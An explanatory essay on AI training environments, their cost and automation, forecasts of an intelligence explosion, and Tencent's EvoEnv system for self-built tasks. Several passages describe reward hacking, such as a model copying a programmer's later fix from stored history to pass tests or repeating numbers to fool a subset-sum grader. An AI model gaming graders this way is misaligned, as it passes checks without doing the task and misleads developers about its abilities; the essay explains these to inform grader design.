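# Whether automated AI researchers could generate their own training environments and tasks

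## What a training environment is and who builds them now

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by predicting text and then, increasingly, by practice. The model attempts a task in a simulated setting called a training environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each attempt gets a score, and the training process makes successful behaviour more likely. People design most of these environments, or at least check and supervise the programs that produce them.

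To take this work over, AI systems that do AI research would have to invent the tasks, build the settings and write the scoring. They would have to do it well enough that developers could manage without deployment data, meaning records and feedback from AI systems doing real work for users. Fast and slow forecasts of AI progress differ on whether they could. Machines already do some of the work, but it is unclear which parts still depend on people and how much those parts matter.

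### From a task to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. With a language model, this runs as a loop. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into generating a task, executing it and giving feedback. Two examples show what happens at each step. Both are of kinds that Barber and Denain describe in an interview study for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

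The first is a coding task. The model receives a snapshot of a software project in which a feature is broken and some tests fail (tests are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should). It is instructed to fix the bug. The model opens files, edits them and runs commands until it ends the attempt. A program then runs the tests and scores the attempt one if the failing tests now pass and the others still pass, and zero otherwise.

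In the office task, the model gets a working copy of Excel with a table of raw sales figures. The instruction is to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. The model clicks cells and enters values, and a program then compares the result with a reference solution.

In either case the model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. After each task, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in higher-scoring attempts more probable and those in lower-scoring attempts less probable. Nobody needs to show the model a correct solution. Because the scores are its only feedback, the model learns whatever the scoring rewards.

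An environment consists of the actions open to the model and the state that those actions change, such as the commands and files in the coding example or the spreadsheet and its contents in the office example. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a set of states that the model cannot see directly, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for what the model observes. Like textbooks, the paper also counts the reward as part of the environment. Professional environment builders tend to group the scoring with the task instead. They define a task as an instruction to reach some goal in an environment, together with a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. Separating tasks from environments is useful because their numbers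 can differ greatly. One Excel copy can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, whereas a frozen software project often supports only one.

Some graders are more complex than a set of tests. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on the trade in training data, gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slide decks. The vendor supplies a copy of PowerPoint and a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good deck. The vendor may hire management consultants or designers to write the rubric, and another language model can then score each deck against it.

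Graders make mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them during training. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. In the coding example, the project's stored history may include a programmer's later fix for the bug, which a model can copy to pass every test. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. The first version of a grader is rarely robust enough. Plato, a startup that builds simulated workplaces, therefore checks both an agent's result and how the agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) reached it, according to the company's own account, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

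### Why a task can be too easy or too hard to teach anything

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a task that the grader accepts. It depends on both the model and the task. For example, one model might fail to fix a bug on nearly every attempt, while a stronger model fixes it easily.

It matters because of the way common training methods extract a lesson from scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. As Li and colleagues set it out, attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ receives the weight

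*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. The same happens if all eight pass. The developer has paid for eight attempts and learned nothing from them about which approach works.

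How often this happens follows from the pass rate *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

At a pass rate of 2%, about 15% of groups are useful and the rest are wasted. The useful share rises to about 94% at a pass rate of 30%, then falls to about 34% at 95%.

Larger groups of attempts help with hard tasks but take more compute. If the model passes a task 2% of the time, about 73% of groups of 64 attempts will include at least one success, as will about 92% of groups of 128. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from several interviewees, who wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A minimum pass rate also helps screen out broken tasks. If no attempt solves a task, the builder cannot tell whether it is very hard or impossible unless somebody solves it independently.

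At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reached around 70%. This cutoff doesn't follow from the formula, since a 70% pass rate gives the same number of mixed groups as a 30% one. The reason is presumably that the model has little left to learn from such a task, and the computing time is better used on a harder one.

Computing wasted on poor tasks is expensive. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that training on a single task takes around $2,400 of computing, according to Barber and Denain. Mechanize has some interest in a high figure, since it makes good tasks look cheap by comparison, but even half that amount would exceed the price of many tasks.

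Developers also need a continuing supply of tasks, because as a model improves, its pass rates rise and it stops learning from tasks that were once the right difficulty. They can delay this by buying tasks of varied difficulty, so that those with a pass rate of zero at the start become learnable later. According to Inc. Russia, Jerry Wu, the chief executive of Halluminate, which builds finance environments, estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, not a measurement, though it is hard to dispute that environments must become more complex.

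### Who does the building, and what they charge

Early in 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI laboratories and the leading ones. Most interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though unusually complex software engineering tasks could in rare cases reach $20,000. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiplied prices by four or five. These figures are rough because the sample is small and anonymous and includes many sellers, but independent interviewees gave similar ranges.

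Several kinds of organisation build training environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialised vendors in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments too. Their main asset is a large pool of experts they can put on a project quickly. The laboratories also have their own teams, and makers of office software are natural partners for environments built around their products.

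Software engineers typically build the environment, while professionals in the relevant field, such as lawyers, doctors or accountants, devise the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary of a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that Turing created with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. Another simulation concerns a wrongful-death lawsuit and includes more than 100 fictional documents.

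Barber and Denain report that the main bottleneck is keeping quality up as production grows, rather than finding such experts. This means managing the contractors, checking their work, and making sure they aren't secretly handing it to a language model. The engineering has a similar problem. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless, buggy website copies, which builders had produced by letting a model write the code without proper checks. So some of the poor quality in this market already comes from automation.

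Companies and investors continued to put money into human work through 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year before, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026) reports these figures from a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million in six months, though this covers all kinds of data and evaluation work, not only environments. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Another vendor, micro1, said in October that it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments. Inc. Russia reports that nearly half of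 the new training-data projects at Scale AI, one of the oldest firms in the business, involved environments by February, and that Halluminate, which has nine staff, claims annualised revenue of over $50 million.

The laboratories' total spending on environments is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. These reports could both be right, because Anthropic may not have committed to the spending it discussed and Wing VC counted only some vendors. Either sum is small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for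 OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

### Three degrees of automation

Reports that AI now builds training environments can mean quite different things, depending on what is left for people to do.

In the mildest case, which is probably routine by now, AI helps human builders. A person picks the job to simulate and decides what counts as a good result, while a model writes code for the copy of the application or drafts the invented emails. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. The comparison seems to leave out the contractors, who receive far more than the staff, so it shows heavy use of AI but not how much of the environment building AI does. Anthropic's finding about programming in general may be a better guide. In sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include deciding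 what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions. If environment building follows the same pattern, a model could write nearly all the code of a grader while a person still determined what it rewards.

A further step is for AI to build from human seeds, meaning human-made material from which a program derives tasks. Coding has gone furthest. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks whose makers started from about 450,000 changes that programmers had submitted to public software projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and software then ran the tests. A task survived only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting material. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer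 DeepSeek, describes a similar process that yielded 24,667 coding tasks for training. At the market price of $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost about $5 million to $49 million, which makes mining attractive even if mined tasks are not equivalent to ones that an expert writes to order. But people had already done much of the work unpaid when they found the bug, judged it worth fixing, fixed it and wrote the tests. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's blog post, says that mining real sources gives the most realistic tasks but limits the builder to what exists, while generating from abstract starting points gives scale and independence.

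In the full version of the idea, AI decides what to build and judges the result, and no person chooses the skill to train, supplies the example or inspects the grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a partial version. Given only a category, such as planning a trip, an agent gathered data from the internet, wrote tools for querying it, proposed a task, and wrote both a solution and a program to check solutions. It revised the two programs until the solution passed the check, then made the task harder and repeated the process. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The agent was still given its category, however, and the filters show only that some answer passes the checking program, not that the program rejects bad answers or that the answers it accepts would be useful to anyone.

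Surveys suggest that automation has been weakest at this last kind of judgement. Huang and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most methods for adapting tasks to a model's progress either handled only tasks with checkable answers or needed people to step in to keep quality high. By mid-2026, Li and colleagues considered techniques for checking the correctness of machine-built environments well established but those for judging their diversity, complexity and fidelity under-researched. People also still wrote most grading rubrics in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, although some firms were trying to have models write them.

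Developers have gone ahead anyway. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the substantive changes in the practice stage of the company's September model were in the data, including large automated pipelines for building environments, with no new training algorithm. ChinaTalk expects vendors' products to lose value as models improve, until a developer could just as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra make a slide-deck environment as buy one. Yet payments to human experts are rising, possibly because automation takes over the kinds of task that models already handle well, while developers pay people for work that models still do badly. If so, strong demand for experts is weak evidence on whether AI could eventually do without them, and direct tests of how well agents write tasks are better evidence.

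## Why fast and slow forecasts of AI progress disagree about training data

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI would change the world once it could do AI research, and much of the disagreement is about training data. An AI system that can do research still needs data from which to learn accountancy, negotiation and drug development. On the fast, research-led view, automated AI researchers make most of this data themselves, inside a data centre. The slow, deployment-led view holds that most of it won't exist until AI systems do real jobs for customers.

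Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which draws on interviews with both camps, traces the dispute to how much real-world data AI needs in order to learn. Both camps broadly agree that general human-level AI will require new discoveries. The fast camp expects these to come quickly once AI does the research, but the slow camp thinks they could take five years, or even twenty or more.

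### The research-led forecast

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, have argued that a software intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and AI progress accelerates without more computing hardware. Suppose a company's AI systems can do its researchers' work, and they find a way to run models with less computing power. The same chips can then run more automated researchers, which find further improvements, and so on.

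The process speeds up or peters out depending on how fast improvements become harder to find. Forecasters express this as a number *r*: each time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles *r* times. If the amount of research done per month rises in proportion to that efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2 this is about 0.7, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 1 the pace is steady, and at *r* = 0.5 every doubling takes twice as long as the last. An explosion needs *r* to be above 1.

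Training data matters here because forecasters estimate *r* from past progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that much of the measured progress may have come from better data, and developers get a good deal of that data from human experts. If automated researchers couldn't keep improving the data themselves, past progress would be a poor guide to future progress. Davidson has called the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of most work on the intelligence explosion. During an explosion, he wrote, AIs would have to generate the data themselves by finding untapped sources, creating virtual environments and performing tasks to produce demonstrations. He thought they were unlikely to have anything as easy to use as the internet. However, internet text is poorly targeted at real tasks, and plentiful AI labour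 might produce a curriculum aimed at the weakest skills.

With this step included, the research-led argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come to match a leading company's human researchers at AI research.
2. On the same hardware, better software gives the company more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
3. Further improvements don't become harder to find fast enough to cancel this gain.
4. The AI researchers can make the tasks, environments and demonstrations from which their successors learn to do still better research.
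5. The resulting systems can learn most other work quickly, from a modest amount of real data.

The first four premises lead to the explosion, and the fifth concerns how its results spread to the rest of the economy. The first premise partly includes the fourth. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stated the case for an intelligence explosion in a 2025 interview, he listed making training environments among the ordinary jobs of AI research. An AI system that matched human researchers at everything would therefore build environments as well as people do. But it would first have to reach that level, and it would then have to build environments for systems more capable than any person.

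AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, tells this story month by month for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain still relies heavily on people, paying them billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks. It combines the recordings with synthetic data and with practice on games, coding challenges and research problems. By March its AI has fully automated coding, so OpenBrain can quickly produce environments for its AI's remaining weak skills, such as large-scale coordination and research taste (judgement about what to study and which experiments to run). Earlier environments gave a model some chips and instructions for an experiment. The new ones give it an internet connection, a few hundred chips and a set of research challenges to work on with a thousand other copies, with higher scores for more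 impressive progress. The scenario assumes that models have by then become good enough at judging subjective qualities of work to decide what counts as impressive.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain starts with AI research because its own code is highly relevant training data and because automatic feedback is easy in coding. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scenario overlooks how little suitable data exists for training a model to reason reliably over projects lasting months. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast back by a few years and then forward again by 11 months, Transformer reports.

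Forethought's September 2026 essay concedes more about the limits of data than the earlier forecasts did. It identifies two obstacles that would arise during an intelligence explosion. The first is a ceiling on quality. Developers now mostly extract skill that already exists in experts' heads or in finished products, for instance by asking a model to rebuild a real piece of software. Above the human level there is nothing left to extract, so AI would have to construct environments that teach it to make better software than any in existence. The second obstacle, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax, is that new ideas come with little training data. Today's models learned about the transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. A technique that AI had just invented would have only a handful of write-ups, so AI would have to produce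 a large and varied body of examples before its successors could master it.

Forethought expects both obstacles to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. It is less confident about the period before the explosion. Data on coding is abundant, but little data shows good research taste, and training in one environment still seems to give only limited help in others. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process. That could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which is the first premise of the argument.

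### The deployment-led forecast

Some people who expect deployment to lead also expect large effects, and disagree with the research-led camp about what comes first. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the training-environment company Mechanize, told Patel that they foresaw explosive economic growth, though Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does only around 2045.

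Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Broad automation is the forecast that AI changes the economy mainly by doing many ordinary jobs, and their argument for it has three premises:

1. Automating ordinary labour is worth much more than automating research.
2. A researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of abilities that AI will be able to do many routine jobs sooner.
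3. Research progress needs the results of experiments as well as thought, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will run short of experiments.

For the first premise, Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% a year by which American labour productivity has grown since 1988. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. For the second, they judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need abstract reasoning alone. The rest involve work such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. AI research doesn't involve tissue samples, so there their argument depends more on the third premise. When they write that research requires both cognitive effort and data, they mean by "data" what researchers learn from running experiments on computers,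 rather than the material that models train on. An AI could therefore be excellent at writing training tasks and still lack the chips to find out which new algorithm works.

Erdil said in the interview with Patel that developers have been able to draw on text that the whole economy put on the internet over about 30 years. He said it would be very difficult to train a leading model on only 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). He thought it plausible that new abilities would need similar kinds of data, and that deploying AI widely would be the most efficient way to get that data. He noted that ChatGPT already collects some data this way, by sometimes showing users two answers and asking which is better. He accepted that a much narrower programme of building and deployment could in principle set off the feedback loop, but he doubted that it would be efficient or that companies would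 choose it when broad deployment was so valuable.

Erdil's example in the interview to support his caution, that the agents of early 2025 couldn't book a flight properly, is now dated. His point about where data comes from doesn't depend on that example, but his own company, Mechanize, complicates it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in 2026 that Mechanize seems to expect practice in purpose-built environments to generalise broadly once there is enough of it, much as learning from text did. If Reed is right, Erdil and Besiroglu now expect more from built environments than the interview suggests, though that doesn't mean they expect AI to supply itself with tasks.

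Patel has presented both arguments. He put the fast one to his guests, but he has also written of the need for a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves rapidly because it is used throughout the economy. Transformer quotes him as suspecting that models will need enormous numbers of step-by-step records of human experts at work in every field where the models are meant to be competent.

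### Reed's four premises and Forethought's replies

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) turned these scattered remarks about data into an argument. He grants for the sake of argument that AI will automate AI research, but denies that superhuman ability in most other fields would soon follow. Forethought's essay contains a contrary premise for each of his four premises.

1. Most skills need practice. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, which is why a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize's description of its work, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that repairs one observed failure. Forethought agrees that trained models generalise badly, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Its contrary premise is that learning methods generalise well. The program AlphaZero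 used the same method to master both games, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots. A better learning method that AI researchers discovered on virtual tasks would probably work on real ones too.

2. AI companies lack the data for this practice. For most jobs, according to Reed, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Coding is the obvious exception, because there the text is the work. Forethought answers that companies could gather the missing records in months. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Many firms would hesitate to hand over their data, but Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them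 more than they would otherwise earn from it, or train a model for one firm's exclusive use.

3. Sample efficiency cannot fix the shortage. Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of data or practice. Even a thousandfold improvement is useless if the amount of relevant data is zero, and Reed doubts that the industry has much of a record of such improvements anyway. Forethought's contrary premise is that an intelligence explosion would probably yield learning methods at least as efficient as a person's, partly because people are proof that such efficiency is possible. AI would then need only as many examples of a job as a human trainee does.

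4. Simulation and synthetic data cannot fix it either. Reed gives two reasons. AI researchers can't tell whether they are succeeding at a job they don't yet understand. And some information exists nowhere until people act: what customers will buy, for example, depends on preferences that they reveal through their choices. He links this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have no source for such information. Forethought replies that it is easier to construct a hard challenge and verify the answer than to solve it. AI could also model its virtual tasks on real ones, with information from the internet, paid experts and firms that use AI. If a new learning method carried over from mathematics to accounting software, a computer game and an antiquated government system, this would be strong evidence that it would carry over to other jobs, and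 AI companies could test it on a few of them.

Reed concludes that AI will acquire most abilities outside coding only through deployment across the economy, unless AI companies recreate parts of the economy, which would also be slow and expensive. He argues that AI that improved in isolation would get better at its own tests without becoming more capable outside them. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

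Forethought agrees with Reed that AI must have real data to learn real jobs, but thinks the explosion can come first. It expects that collecting the data afterwards would be quick, so AI could automate most work in competitive industries within about a year. Reed thinks the data has to be collected along the way, because without it the AI researchers would have no reliable way to compare learning methods. He allows that coding and some marketing and legal work are exceptions, since an AI company can be its own customer.

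Reed told Transformer that his doubts extend to AI research itself, which involves running enormous computing clusters and coordinating many lines of work. Much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, already sees a similar shortage. His company needs expert attackers to train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, but there are few such experts. He warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

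Davidson's answer to such problems was that "the market economy will find a way". Over the past two years, developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses they use around 20% of their computing to generate data. Spending on this scale can buy many recordings and environments, but Reed's objection is about the time it takes to learn which ones work. The two camps are closest on this point, since Forethought also thinks that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. They disagree much more about what would happen once AI research is automated.

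### Three claims about what AI could teach itself

The question of whether AI can generate its own training data covers at least three claims, and the forecasts don't all depend on the same one. People on both sides sometimes treat these claims as a single question.

The narrowest claim is that AI can write tasks for AI research, such as making a model train faster on given chips or finding the fault in an experiment. An AI company owns the setting for this work, its experts are close by, and programs can test much of the output. A broader claim is that AI can write tasks for most paid computer work, like drafting contracts, closing a firm's monthly accounts or handling complaints. AI could copy the software used in these jobs fairly easily, but somebody has to know what a good contract is. The broadest claim is that AI can write tasks that teach everything deployment would teach, including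 whether customers will buy a new product, how a competitor responds to a price cut and which of an office's unwritten rules matter. This also covers tasks that don't exist yet, because people's jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, a possibility Reed credits to Herbie Bradley, another writer on AI.

The table sets out what each forecast implies about these claims.

| Forecast | AI can write tasks for AI research | AI can write tasks for most paid computer work | AI can write tasks for everything deployment would teach |
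|---|---|---|---|
| A software intelligence explosion (Forethought) | Must be true | Need not be true | Need not be true |
| Rapid automation of other work after the explosion (Forethought) | Must be true | Helps, but need not be fully true | Need not be true if AI learns quickly from real data |
| Mastery of nearly everything inside an isolated data centre (the view Reed attacks) | Must be true | Must be true, unless skills carry over without practice | Must be true, unless skills carry over without practice |
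| Broad automation before any explosion (Erdil and Barnett) | May be true | May be true if deployment is still worth more or teaches more cheaply | May be true if deployment is still worth more or teaches more cheaply |
| Deployment as the only source of most skills (Reed) | May be true | Must be false for most work outside coding | Must be false |

AI 2027 does not fit into a single row of the table. Its explosion begins with AI research, so it first depends on the most limited claim. But AI then overtakes people at all tasks before the end of 2027, while OpenBrain holds back its best models for its own research. To reach that point, the company's AI would have to write useful tasks for much of the other work people do, or learn that work from very little real experience. The scenario relies at least partly on efficient learning, since the gap between human and AI learning efficiency is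 closing rapidly by October.

Forethought's plan for the period after an explosion also includes data outside the usual two categories. Recordings of 1,000 accountants at work would be neither generated by AI nor collected from AI systems already doing the accountants' jobs. If such recordings are good enough, AI could spread quickly through the economy even if it could never simulate a market. Forethought's forecast could therefore hold even if Reed is right about markets, unless he is also right that AI researchers need real problems to find a good learning method at all.

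Excellent AI-written research tasks would support the fourth premise of the research-led argument but do little to weaken Erdil and Barnett's case, because their case rests on the value of ordinary labour and the need for experiments. Good AI-written tasks for ordinary computer work would weaken the deployment-led view more. They would contradict Reed's fourth premise for much of the economy, and they would weaken Erdil's point about efficiency, since a developer could train a model for a job before it had any customers for that work.

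## Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Before an AI system can write tasks that teach it accountancy or AI research, it has to be able to learn from tasks it wrote itself, and it isn't obvious that it can. The writer of a task normally knows the answer, and a model that already knows the answer has little to learn from the task. The solution is to find tasks that a model can pose and grade correctly even though it often fails to solve them.

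### Self-play in board games

The best-known success is in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with random moves and no information beyond the rules. At each turn, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. The rules scored each finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then moved the network's forecasts closer to the actual result and its preferred moves closer to those the search had favoured. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish. The fully trained version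 won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

The rules of chess set the starting position, define what each move does, and determine the result automatically and without error, so no style of play can make a loss count as a win. When a learner plays against itself, the difficulty also rises as it improves, because its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is.

Most work has no such rules. If a model trains on mathematics problems it writes itself and also works out the answer key, the key will contain the same mistakes as its attempts, and training will reinforce them. Some methods take the model's most common answer as the correct one, which makes the key somewhat more accurate, but the key still depends on the model's own answers.

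### Easy as code, or easy to check

A task has solve-verify asymmetry when its answers are easier to check, or to compute with code, than they are for the model to work out. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Tencent called EvoEnv on this idea. Their paper, *Learning to Build the Environment*, distinguishes two forms of the asymmetry.

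Some tasks are easy to solve with code but hard to work through in words. A single Python command can sort 200 numbers, but a model that has to write out the sorted list without running code can easily drop one. The same is true of dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the results. A short program can use it to work out which of 40 items to pack for the greatest value under a weight limit, but doing this in words takes hundreds of steps, and errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time gets 200 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time. The model can therefore write a program whose answers are more reliable than its own. This advantage disappears if the solver can run code too. Such practice is meant to improve careful reasoning in general, since sorting numbers by hand is not a useful skill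 for a language model in itself.

In the other form, an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An example is the subset-sum problem, which asks for some numbers from a list that add up to a target. A program can make one by planting the answer first. Say it picks 7, 19, 23 and 31, which add up to 80. It then mixes in 12, 28, 36 and 44, and shows the model the shuffled list:

28, 7, 44, 31, 12, 36, 23, 19

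The instruction is to find numbers from this list that add up to 80. There are 255 possible selections, and two of them are right: the planted one, and 36 + 44, which the program did not plan. A good grader accepts both, because it adds up the numbers in the reply instead of comparing them with the stored answer. It also has to check that the reply uses each number only as often as the list does. Otherwise 28, 28, 12 and 12 would pass, and a model in training might well find that trick. With 20 numbers there are over a million selections, yet the puzzle is hardly more work to make or to check. (A solver with a computer could still find the answer quickly, so for such a solver the list would have to be longer and the numbers much larger.)

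### How EvoEnv builds and filters environments

In EvoEnv a single language model alternates between writing environments and solving the tasks that come out of them. What Shi and colleagues call an environment is a small Python program, and the model answers each question in one go without acting over many steps. The program has three parts:

- A generator takes a random starting number and a difficulty setting, and produces the hidden details of a task along with a correct answer.
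- A prompt function turns those details into a question in ordinary language.
- A scorer, which is the grader, reads the reply and gives it a score.

One program can therefore produce any number of fresh tasks. The model starts from ten human-made seeds, including a sorting task, a packing problem and a subset-sum problem, and writes new environments after seeing examples. Each candidate then goes through five automatic layers of validation:

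1. The code is readable Python and contains the required parts.
2. It runs from start to finish at several difficulty settings.
3. The same starting number always gives the same question and answer.
4. Different starting numbers and difficulty settings give different questions and answers.
5. The grader accepts the stored answer and rejects altered or garbled ones, and the code that reads the reply doesn't leak the answer.

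A program can pass all five layers and still be wrong. The task might be to find the best way to pack a bag, while the program computes only a decent one. The same model therefore reviews the code three times, along with sample tasks, and a single rejection excludes the environment. The reviews don't affect the model's reward for writing environments, so training doesn't directly teach it to write flawed code that passes its own reviews.

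Shi and colleagues checked this step on 79 environments that had passed all five layers. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, found bugs in 35 of them. The small model's three reviews caught about 88% of these 35, while a single review caught about a third. By these figures, roughly 9% of the environments that survived review were still faulty, and GPT-5.4 may have missed some bugs.

The next filter is difficulty. The current model tries up to eight tasks from the candidate environment, once each, and EvoEnv excludes the environment if it passes none or all of them. The reward for writing a valid environment includes a term that depends on the pass rate *p*:

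exp(−(*p* − 0.3)² / 2σ²)

This term is largest at a pass rate of 0.3, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks as the pass rate moves away from 0.3. A pass rate of 0.5 would produce slightly more groups with both passes and failures, but Shi and colleagues chose the lower target because tasks that a model solves half the time soon become too easy as it improves.

The model could keep rewriting the first design that worked, so EvoEnv compares each new environment with earlier ones. A separate, frozen model converts the environment's question and code into lists of numbers that a program can compare. EvoEnv finds the most similar earlier question and the most similar earlier code, averages the two similarity scores, and excludes the environment if the average is 0.8 or higher. Comparing both catches old code paired with a new question, as well as an old question paired with rewritten code. The model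 also earns a novelty bonus, which grows when recent environments look alike.

An environment that passes validation, review, the difficulty filter and the novelty check joins the training pool. EvoEnv then freezes the environment's code, so nothing the model later learns can change which answers count as correct. After five rounds of use, EvoEnv retires the environment and may show it to the model as an example for writing new ones.

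### What EvoEnv achieved

Shi and colleagues trained three small models for 100 steps each and compared EvoEnv with other training methods. In R-Zero, the model writes questions and labels them by majority vote. DAPO uses a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and RLVE uses a fixed set of human-written environments. The table gives average scores, in percent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and coding.

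| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | DAPO | RLVE | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

Only EvoEnv improved all three models. The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking matters most, because that model was already strong for its size and both kinds of fixed material made it worse. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed tasks no longer suiting the model, and a run with the Instruct model fits that explanation. As EvoEnv's environments grew harder, the Instruct model's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61, but its accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With fixed environments, accuracy stayed near 72%.

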